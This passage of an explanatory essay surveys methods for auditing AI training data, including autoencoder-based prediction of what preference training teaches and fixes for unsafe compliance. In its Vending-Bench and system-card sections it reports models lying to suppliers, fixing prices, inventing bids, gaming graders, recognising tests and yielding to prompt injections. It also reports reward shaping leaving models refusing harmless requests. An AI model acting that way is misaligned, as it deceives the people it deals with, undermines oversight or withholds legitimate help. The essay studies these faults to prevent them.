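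Bhalla's group trained an autoencoder on general text and chat conversations without specifying which ideas it should find. It has about 65,000 features, of which about 128 are active at a typical token. They had GPT-5-mini describe features from examples that activated them. Autoencoders often split one idea into several narrow features, so they sorted features that tend to occur in the same texts into 814 groups.

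### Comparing chosen and rejected responses

The researchers next sorted the preference pairs into 512 topics, with a median of about 400 pairs each. They used each feature group's total activity across both responses, ignoring which response was preferred. Sorting the pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would have guaranteed that such differences appeared within the topics.

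For every pair, they then scored each feature group:

u = (features present only in the chosen response − features present only in the rejected one) / features in the group

A feature counts as present if it is active on more than 1% of the response's tokens. In a group of ten features, if four appear only in the chosen response and one appears only in the rejected response, u is 0.3. For each combination of topic and feature group, they calculated

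Δ = average u within the topic − average u in all other topics

and compared it with the amount of variation expected by chance (a Welch test). Subtracting the other topics matters because chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset, which gives almost any feature more opportunity to appear in them.

There are about 417,000 combinations, so some will show large differences by chance. The researchers split the data in half and kept only combinations whose effect had the same sign in both halves. This check alone removes only about half of the combinations with no real effect. They also ranked combinations by the smaller of the two effects, which is a stronger safeguard because a combination needs a large effect in both halves to rank high.

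A second version of the method selects preference pairs whose prompts activate similar features, then tests whether their chosen and rejected responses differ in a way that those in the rest of the dataset do not. This can distinguish data that reward refusing dangerous requests from data that reward refusing harmless requests for advice.

### What the fit of 0.9 measures

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's fine-tuning examples and then used direct preference optimisation to train it on Dolci's preference pairs. They had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after the preference stage. For each feature group, they compared the difference between chosen and rejected responses in the data with the change in the model's responses.

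The reported R² of 0.9 means the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.95. The version that starts from prompts did less well, with an R² of 0.58. Many of its prompt groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

An R² of 0.9 is strong evidence that the method can predict broad changes, such as more formatting or a different tone, but it does not mean that the method predicts 90% of the behaviours a user would notice. The test covered one model and one dataset, used prompts from that dataset, and measured both the prediction and the outcome with the same autoencoder. Part of the fit could come from a single broad change, such as longer responses, that affects many feature groups.

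Goodfire argues that a language model reading a dataset has to guess what another model will learn, while its own method measures this directly. The paper does not directly compare the two or report how well a simple count of words and formatting marks would have predicted the same changes.

### What the researchers found in Dolci

The method flagged many pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one refused. Many of these requests used a fictional setting as an excuse, such as one that asked the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer. Preference training did weaken Llama's safeguards, raising its rate of harmful responses from 15.7% to 21.7%. Its compliance with harmless requests also rose, from 88.8% to 98.8%.

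Another group of prompts asked for resources on sensitive topics, such as the stigma of unemployment. The chosen responses included many more web links. From preference training, the model learned to make its answers look well sourced, but not to find real sources. It gave 412 broken links in answer to 100 such prompts, up from 37 before the training.

Flattery increased in a much narrower setting. On general tests of flattery, the model scored about the same before and after preference training. But when users asked physics questions full of nonsense equations, its praise for the question rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 7. In one Dolci example, a frustrated user wanted to know what a photon is. The chosen response called the user's concern "profoundly valid", while the rejected response offered a vague definition and then praised its own accuracy. A person could reasonably prefer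 the chosen response for its physics, so the flattery may be an incidental cue that accompanied better explanations.

The oddest finding was a genre of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen responses wrote the scene in detail, while the rejected ones politely declined. A developer probably wouldn't think to write a test for this in advance. Other pairs of responses taught the model to recognise well-known test datasets. Its success rate at naming a test from a description rose from 8% to 25%, which could make later test scores less trustworthy.

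These cases show the method's main advantage over a fixed list of tests, which is that it can find patterns nobody suspected, such as the pond stories. A person still had to look through the ranked groups and decide which mattered. The paper does not report how many highly ranked groups turned out to be harmless or meaningless, so the method's false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Four repairs and the equation behind them

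Once developers know about an unwanted trait, they can try to stop the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues compare four ways of doing this, all based on a standard result about the ideal outcome of preference training:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the probability that the model gave response y to prompt x before training, π* is the probability afterwards, and r is the reward implied by the preferences. β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If the reward is a sum of parts, one for each trait, then each trait multiplies the probability of a response by its own factor. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, and the reward for flattery triples the weight of one, so that their probabilities become 75% and 25%. A successful repair divides out the factor of three and returns both to 50%.

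In direct preference optimisation, this becomes an extra term in the loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β · Δ_θ + λ · ΔA_u)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Δ_θ is how much more the model favours the chosen response than it did before training, and ΔA_u is how much more strongly the chosen response shows the unwanted trait u. If the trait already accounts for the preference, the loss is lower and the model learns less from the pair. At the start of training, when Δ_θ is 0, an added term of 2 reduces the pair's influence to about a quarter of its normal strength.

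Reward shaping calculates the trait's score from a feature or direction in the model's activity and adds the term directly to the reward. Reversing the sign of λ strengthens the trait instead.

Inoculation prompting achieves a similar effect through the prompt. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as using emoji liberally. The instruction already makes emoji likely, so training does less to make the model use them everywhere. Developers then remove the instruction before deployment.

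Activation steering uses a vector instead of the instruction. During training, developers add a vector for the trait to the model's activations, which makes the trait likely without any change to the weights. They remove the vector afterwards.

Data filtering deletes the examples, or the individual tokens, in which the trait explains the preference. There is then nothing left to cancel.

The shared equation assumes that traits are independent, which is often false. Attempts to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold type, usually made other kinds rarer too. Repairs based on autoencoder features were more selective but reduced the formatting less, probably because bold type was spread over several features and the repair used only some of them.

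### A planted trait

To test the four repairs, the researchers planted traits in the data by rewriting about 5% of the fine-tuning responses and replacing about 5% of the preference pairs. In one version, the new responses used the word "goblin" in unrelated explanations, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of test tasks. All four repairs made the planted traits less common, but filtering tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits such as overconfidence than for a single word.

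Goodfire says that its method also identified the goblins in the data, but the experiment in the paper did not test this. Goodfire started with the known trait, had GPT-4.1 mini write examples with and without it, and used them to build a direction for the repairs. Goblins appeared in one example out of twenty, so a simple word count would also have found them. The planted trait was about fifty times as common as many of the prompt groups in Dolci, so finding it is little evidence that the method would find something as rare as the pond stories.

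### Which faults the repairs fixed

The repairs worked best on safeguards. The table gives the rate of harmful responses under the best setting the researchers found for each repair. They trained the three smaller models on Dolci's preference data and the largest on Tülu 3's.

| Model | Before preference training | Ordinary preference training | Filtering 5% of pairs | Steering | Reward shaping |
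|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 0.3% |

The models kept most or all of the gains in general ability from preference training. Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, but it made the models refuse harmless requests more often. Olmo 3 7B complied with 98.0% of harmless requests after ordinary preference training, but only 80.4% with reward shaping. With filtering, it complied with 93.2%, and the other three models stayed at 94% or above. Filtering may therefore be the better choice for a developer who wants to avoid needless refusals. The researchers left inoculation prompting out of this comparison because it brought no consistent improvement.

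The narrower faults were much harder to repair. This table shows the best result for each on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Fault | Before preference training | Ordinary preference training | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links, 100 prompts | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsense physics, 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Pond fan fiction, average content score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Naming the test dataset | 8% | 25% | 23% |

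The repair for invented links deleted 9,732 pairs whose chosen responses contained links. It produced the only statistically significant reduction, but the model still invented almost ten times as many links as it had before training.

The failed repairs also weaken the claim that the method finds the examples responsible for a behaviour. If the flagged examples caused the behaviour, deleting them should reduce it. When the researchers deleted the fan-fiction group, the score rose slightly, to 3.91. When they deleted the group about test datasets, the model's success at naming those datasets rose from 25% to 28%. These increases may be noise, but neither result supports the claim.

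The researchers suggest that other data reinforced the same habits. They found much more of the fan fiction in the earlier fine-tuning data, so the model already had the habit when preference training began. If they are right, the method identified examples that matched the behaviour but did not find all of its causes. The evidence is better for safeguards, where deleting pairs reduced harmful responses in all four models. But the researchers chose those pairs with a general measure of refusal instead of deleting only the groups the method had flagged.

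### Predicting what annotators prefer

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, also apply sparse autoencoders to preference data, but do not use the model that will train on it. They convert each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a small autoencoder on these differences, with only 32 features, about four of them active for each pair. GPT-5 describes each feature after comparing five pairs in which that feature is strong, and another model checks the description on 300 new pairs.

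The last step estimates how each feature affects the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βⱼ zⱼ + γ ℓ)

Here zⱼ is how much more response A shows feature j than response B does, and ℓ is the difference in their lengths. Including ℓ keeps the method from crediting a feature merely because it makes responses longer.

Across seven datasets, the 32 features predicted the annotators' choices with an average score of 0.672, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model trained directly on the choices scored 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. They kept 84% of the advantage of the full embeddings. These figures cannot be compared with Bhalla's R², because they measure how well the features predict people's choices, while the R² concerns changes in a trained model.

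The method found that refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. In another dataset, Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered that chance by 34 points. Most annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggested they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the prompts. A model trained on this data could learn to avoid sustainability even where it is relevant.

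Movva and colleagues tested one finding by retraining a reward model. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly showed the preference against refusals. A reward model trained on the original data got 8.9% of safety questions right on a standard test, below the 25% expected from guessing. When trained with the swapped labels, it got 46.2%, and its other scores barely changed. This is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation, although the test used a reward model, not an assistant.

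The researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Their method would therefore probably miss a cue like the LaTeX that led Tülu 3 to invent SymPy results.

Asking a language model to name the important differences is simpler, but it may leave much more out. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) had a model propose reasons for choosing one option over another and condense them into 15 named dimensions. For answers written by language models, those dimensions captured about 6% of the variation between responses. An auditor cannot assume that the rest has no effect on training, even if most of it doesn't affect people's choices.

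### Checking for a trait named in advance

If an auditor already suspects a trait, a persona vector can measure it without an autoencoder. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2025. In the version that Bhalla and colleagues used, a language model writes five pairs of opposing instructions, for example to be playful and to avoid being playful. The model under study answers 240 questions under each instruction, which gives 2,400 answers, and a judge discards those that do not fit. The vector is then

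V = average activity when showing the trait − average activity when not showing it

An auditor can measure how far the chosen and rejected responses in a dataset point along V, the trait's persona vector. If the chosen responses point further along it, training will probably strengthen the trait. Bhalla's group used persona vectors to make a model more playful, which worked well, but did not test whether the vectors predict what training will teach. Auditors also can't use a persona vector to find a trait that nobody thought to name.

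*From Data to Behavior* (2026) forecasts the effects of training more directly. Before training, it runs the model on every training example, averages the model's internal activity at the last token, and adds this average to the model's activity while it answers test questions. If the answers become biased or unsafe, the method predicts that training on the data would have a similar effect. The auditor does not have to name the features but still needs questions that would expose the behaviour. The forecast also depends on training having much the same effect as adding a fixed vector, which is only sometimes true.

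### Features the autoencoder lacks

Bhalla's autoencoder accounted for 83% of the variation in the model's activity on Dolci. The missing 17% could include features that matter for training, and so could a much smaller gap. In the earlier owl calculation, each example leaned towards owls by only 0.01. A feature with the same share of the model's internal activity would make up one ten-thousandth (0.01 squared) of the variation in each example, so an autoencoder could rebuild the activity almost perfectly without representing that feature.

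The statistical steps can also discard weak signals, because a feature active on fewer than 1% of a response's tokens counts as absent. Comparing each topic with the others cancels any trait that favours chosen responses equally throughout the dataset, as a hidden trait from a single teacher model might. Some hidden traits may leave nothing to detect at this stage, as Hadley and Gultepe found with number lists.

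### Features that form during training

An autoencoder trained beforehand can describe only what the model already represents. If preference training created a new feature, the autoencoder would miss it in both the prediction and the measured outcome, so the R² could still be 0.9.

New features may be uncommon in ordinary preference training, which seems mostly to strengthen or weaken existing behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues had to plant their traits in the fine-tuning data as well, because preference training alone could not teach an unfamiliar trait without damaging the model's other abilities. But a side effect can be hard to predict even when the model already has every feature involved. The small model that came to tolerate drinking and driving after training on answers about frozen peas may have been such a case. Every fault the researchers reported in Dolci was visible in the chosen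 responses, so their results do not show that the method can predict this kind of side effect.

The method also needs the responses to exist before training, but in reinforcement learning the model writes them during training. Goodfire lists reinforcement learning as future work. Examining preference pairs could not have revealed ChatGPT's goblin habit at its source, which was the reward for a nerdy style.

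## Is auditing datasets worth what it costs?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes some consequences of removing training that had taught the previous version bad habits. The company left out business-skills training because it had contributed to Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty. That training had also covered how to deal with other AI agents that try to cheat the model.

### What changed after the removal

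Anthropic says little about how it found the cause, only that it monitors and investigates how different training environments affect alignment. An environment is usually a simulated task in which the model writes its own responses during training and reinforcement learning rewards good results. If that happened here, nobody could have found dishonest answers by reading the tasks beforehand. The discovery also came only after release, so the case is better evidence for tracing a known problem than for auditing data in advance.

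The dishonesty had appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. Andon Labs, which made the simulation, had seen Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models engage in practices such as price-fixing and lying about refunds. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and showed none of the other deceptive behaviour. It seemed to turn down unethical moves out of fear of the consequences, whereas some older models had given ethical reasons.

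Honesty improved elsewhere too. According to Anthropic's announcement, Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code go unmentioned. In another test, overconfidence fell tenfold. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* credits the gain in honesty at least partly to the removal. That is plausible, but other changes between the two versions could also have contributed.

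Some results got worse. The table includes prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The prompt injection figures are success rates per attempt, with the models reasoning before they act and without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, final balance at maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
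| Vending-Bench 2, final balance at high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Prompt injections while operating a computer | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Prompt injections while writing code | 2.34% | 7.03% |
| Prompt injections while browsing the web | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Anthropic attributes the lower earnings to the missing training, which left Opus 4.8 easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and paid honest ones about twice as much. But part of the loss at maximum effort probably occurred because Opus 4.8 reasoned at about five times the length and so had to condense its record of earlier events more than twice as often. The gap between the two models was about $7,900 at maximum effort and about $2,200 at high effort.

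It is less clear why Opus 4.8 resisted prompt injection less well. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly suspects the same removal, because a model that no longer practises against adversarial agents should be easier to trick. Anthropic does not draw that connection. It says Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an attack less often, so the model may have become less suspicious in general, for whatever reason.

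The size of the loss is also uncertain. The computer-use test had only 14 scenarios. With 200 attempts at each, the attacker succeeded in one scenario against Opus 4.7 and in seven against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did better in web browsing, but testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which put Opus 4.7 at a disadvantage. Additional safeguards cut successful browser attacks on Opus 4.8 to 0.5% of attempts, but lowered the computer-use rate only to 5.11%. To measure the loss caused by the removal alone, Anthropic would have to compare two models that differ only in this training.

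Some of the old behaviour soon returned. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released less than two weeks after Opus 4.8, the model falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

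Resistance to attack also returned. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, prompt injections during computer use succeeded 0.54% of the time against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The model also scored better on Anthropic's general alignment tests, so a model can evidently resist manipulation without becoming more dishonest on those tests. In a business test, however, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored refund requests while reaching a record average balance of $11,182. Good results do not seem to require such conduct. In competition with other models, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

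### What an audit can offer

An audit that found the problem before training would have spared customers from it during the six weeks they used Opus 4.7 before its successor arrived. Problems are also easier to correct early. OpenAI, for example, found the source of ChatGPT's goblins too late to keep them out of GPT-5.5.

A second advantage is that an auditor can find behaviour that nobody thought to test, as Bhalla and colleagues did with the pond stories. This matters more as models get better at recognising tests, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes a good test result less reassuring. Auditing a dataset avoids this problem because the data doesn't change when someone examines it. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to tell records of real use from artificial copies of the same tasks, the model was right 79% of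 the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports 84% on a later version of the test for Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5.

Anthropic also examines what its models write during reinforcement learning. For Opus 4.8, it sampled several hundred thousand records of training episodes. Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated how surprising or concerning each one was, and several researchers reviewed the summaries. In about 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Someone who read 100 random episodes would have had about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case.

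Someone who reads only the records will miss anything that appears only in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* notes that the model's internal activity showed awareness of being graded in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading. The two percentages measure different things, because being aware of a grader is less serious than trying to game it.

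An audit can also show developers what to change, whereas a behavioural test may only show that something is wrong. The simplest response is to delete the data, but developers can also keep the data and add counterexamples, as Murray and colleagues did with real inventions, or use one of the repairs for preference data. Similarly, Anthropic is developing new training that would improve business skills while keeping the model honest.

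### Objections and replies

One objection is that nobody can certify a dataset as safe for every use, because what a model learns from it depends on the model and on the rest of the data. A developer who has already chosen the model and the final data mixture has an easier task, and most of the side effects that Ye and colleagues found carried over to other models. But the most surprising ones carried over less often, so this reply is weakest for the side effects that an audit would be most useful for finding.

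Another objection is that outsiders rarely have the data. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8's training material in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public information from the web, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Andon Labs could observe Opus 4.7's deception but had no way to connect it to a particular part of the training. This limits who can carry out an audit, though not whether audits work. Developers have their own data, and so do the many companies that fine-tune a model for their own purposes. For everyone else, the lack of access is a reason to ask developers to admit independent auditors, or to publish the data as the Allen Institute did with Tülu 3.

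The hardest objection to answer is that developers could instead train a small model on the data and test it. Fine-tuning a small model can take less than an hour, and testing it measures side effects instead of predicting them. Both researchers and language models predicted side effects badly, so this is often the better way to spend the money. The objection is even stronger for image classifiers, because an ordinary adversarial attack finds non-robust features directly and adversarial training reduces the model's reliance on them.

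Trial runs also have gaps. A small model may not learn what a large one will, as Schreiber and Goldstein's results with insecure code suggest. A trial also detects only the behaviours that somebody tests for, and it does not identify the examples that caused them. Reading the data can help with these last two problems. Combining the two approaches also works better than using either alone, as it did for Egler and colleagues' agent.

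### An illustrative calculation

An audit of a single training mixture, like the screening of fine-tuning jobs, can produce more false alarms than real findings. In a hypothetical case, an auditor sorts a mixture into 10,000 clusters of similar examples, 20 of which would teach the model something harmful. If the audit catches 90% of the harmful clusters and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it produces 18 real findings and 499 false alarms.

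| | Harmful clusters | Harmless clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 499 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,481 |

Only 18 of the 517 flags are correct, or about one in 29. Even that assumes better accuracy than Egler and colleagues found in their tests, where the best combination of tools caught about 60% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. At that detection rate, the audit would find 12 harmful clusters, with the same 499 false alarms.

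Whether this is worth doing depends on what a correct flag saves and what a wrong one costs. If H is the value of catching one harmful cluster, c the cost of checking one flag and A the cost of running the audit, the audit pays for itself when

18H > 517c + A

Even if running the audit is free, it is worthwhile only if catching a harmful cluster is worth at least 29 times the cost of checking a flag. That condition may be easy to meet. An expert who spent ten minutes on each flag would need 86 hours to check them all, or just under five hours for each harmful cluster found. Anthropic's entire alignment assessment of Opus 4.8 took over a hundred hours of expert time, so the labour would be substantial, but a large developer could afford it.

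The bigger difficulty is that ten minutes of reading may not be enough to tell whether a flagged cluster is harmful. The researchers in Ye and colleagues' study usually failed to pick the intended side effect, although they spent less than ten minutes on each dataset. Deleting every flagged cluster would avoid the need for judgement, but it would remove about 5% of the data if the clusters are of equal size, and the model might need one of the 499 harmless clusters to learn to recognise a scam.

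A second check would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave about 16 harmful clusters and 25 harmless ones flagged, so roughly two flags in five would be correct. Asking a similar language model to read the same examples would probably help less, since it would tend to make the same mistakes.

The second check could instead be a trial run. Fine-tuning a small model on each flagged cluster separately would take 517 runs. Testing the clusters in groups of six, then retesting each cluster from the harmful groups individually, would take at most 195 runs (87 for the groups and up to 108 for individual clusters). This assumes that a harmful cluster has the same effect in a group as it does alone and that the tests detect it, neither of which is guaranteed.

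Knowing what to look for helps most. Suppose a model has started lying to suppliers, and investigators can use that subject to narrow the search to 500 clusters that include all 20 harmful ones. The same audit would then produce 18 correct flags and only 24 false alarms. This is one reason investigators have had more success tracing visible habits to their source than searching a whole dataset for unknown ones. It also suggests starting with new data or data from an unfamiliar source, where problems are more likely, before checking material already used to train several well-behaved models.

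### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has two sets of rules that affect training data. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and some medical devices. Developers must record where their data came from and how they prepared it, and check it for gaps and for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

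These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports the new dates.

Article 10 could expose some incidental cues. It requires developers to consider the setting where people will use their system, so those building a pneumonia detector would have reason to compare scans from different hospitals, and might notice that the network was recognising the metal token instead of the disease. But an examination for bias and errors would be unlikely to reveal non-robust features. Article 15 is more relevant to these because it requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them, including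 adversarial examples where appropriate. Developers would meet that requirement by testing and strengthening the finished system, regardless of what they know about its data.

General-purpose models such as Claude come under different rules. Their developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. This rule has applied to new models since August 2025 and will apply to older ones from August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main types and sources of data, approximate amounts, the names of large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material. One purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders find out whether a developer may have used their work.

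An outsider might learn from such a summary that a model had trained on a particular programming dataset, but not that the word "elucidate" appeared mostly in that dataset or that the model had learned to answer the word with code. Similarly, describing Opus 4.7's business training as a category of data would not have revealed that the training encouraged dishonesty.

The Act also requires developers of most general-purpose models to keep fuller technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request. In it, developers must explain how they obtained and selected their data and how they checked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. A regulator could learn from this that a developer never looked for misleading patterns, but the developer does not have to show what the model learned from the data.
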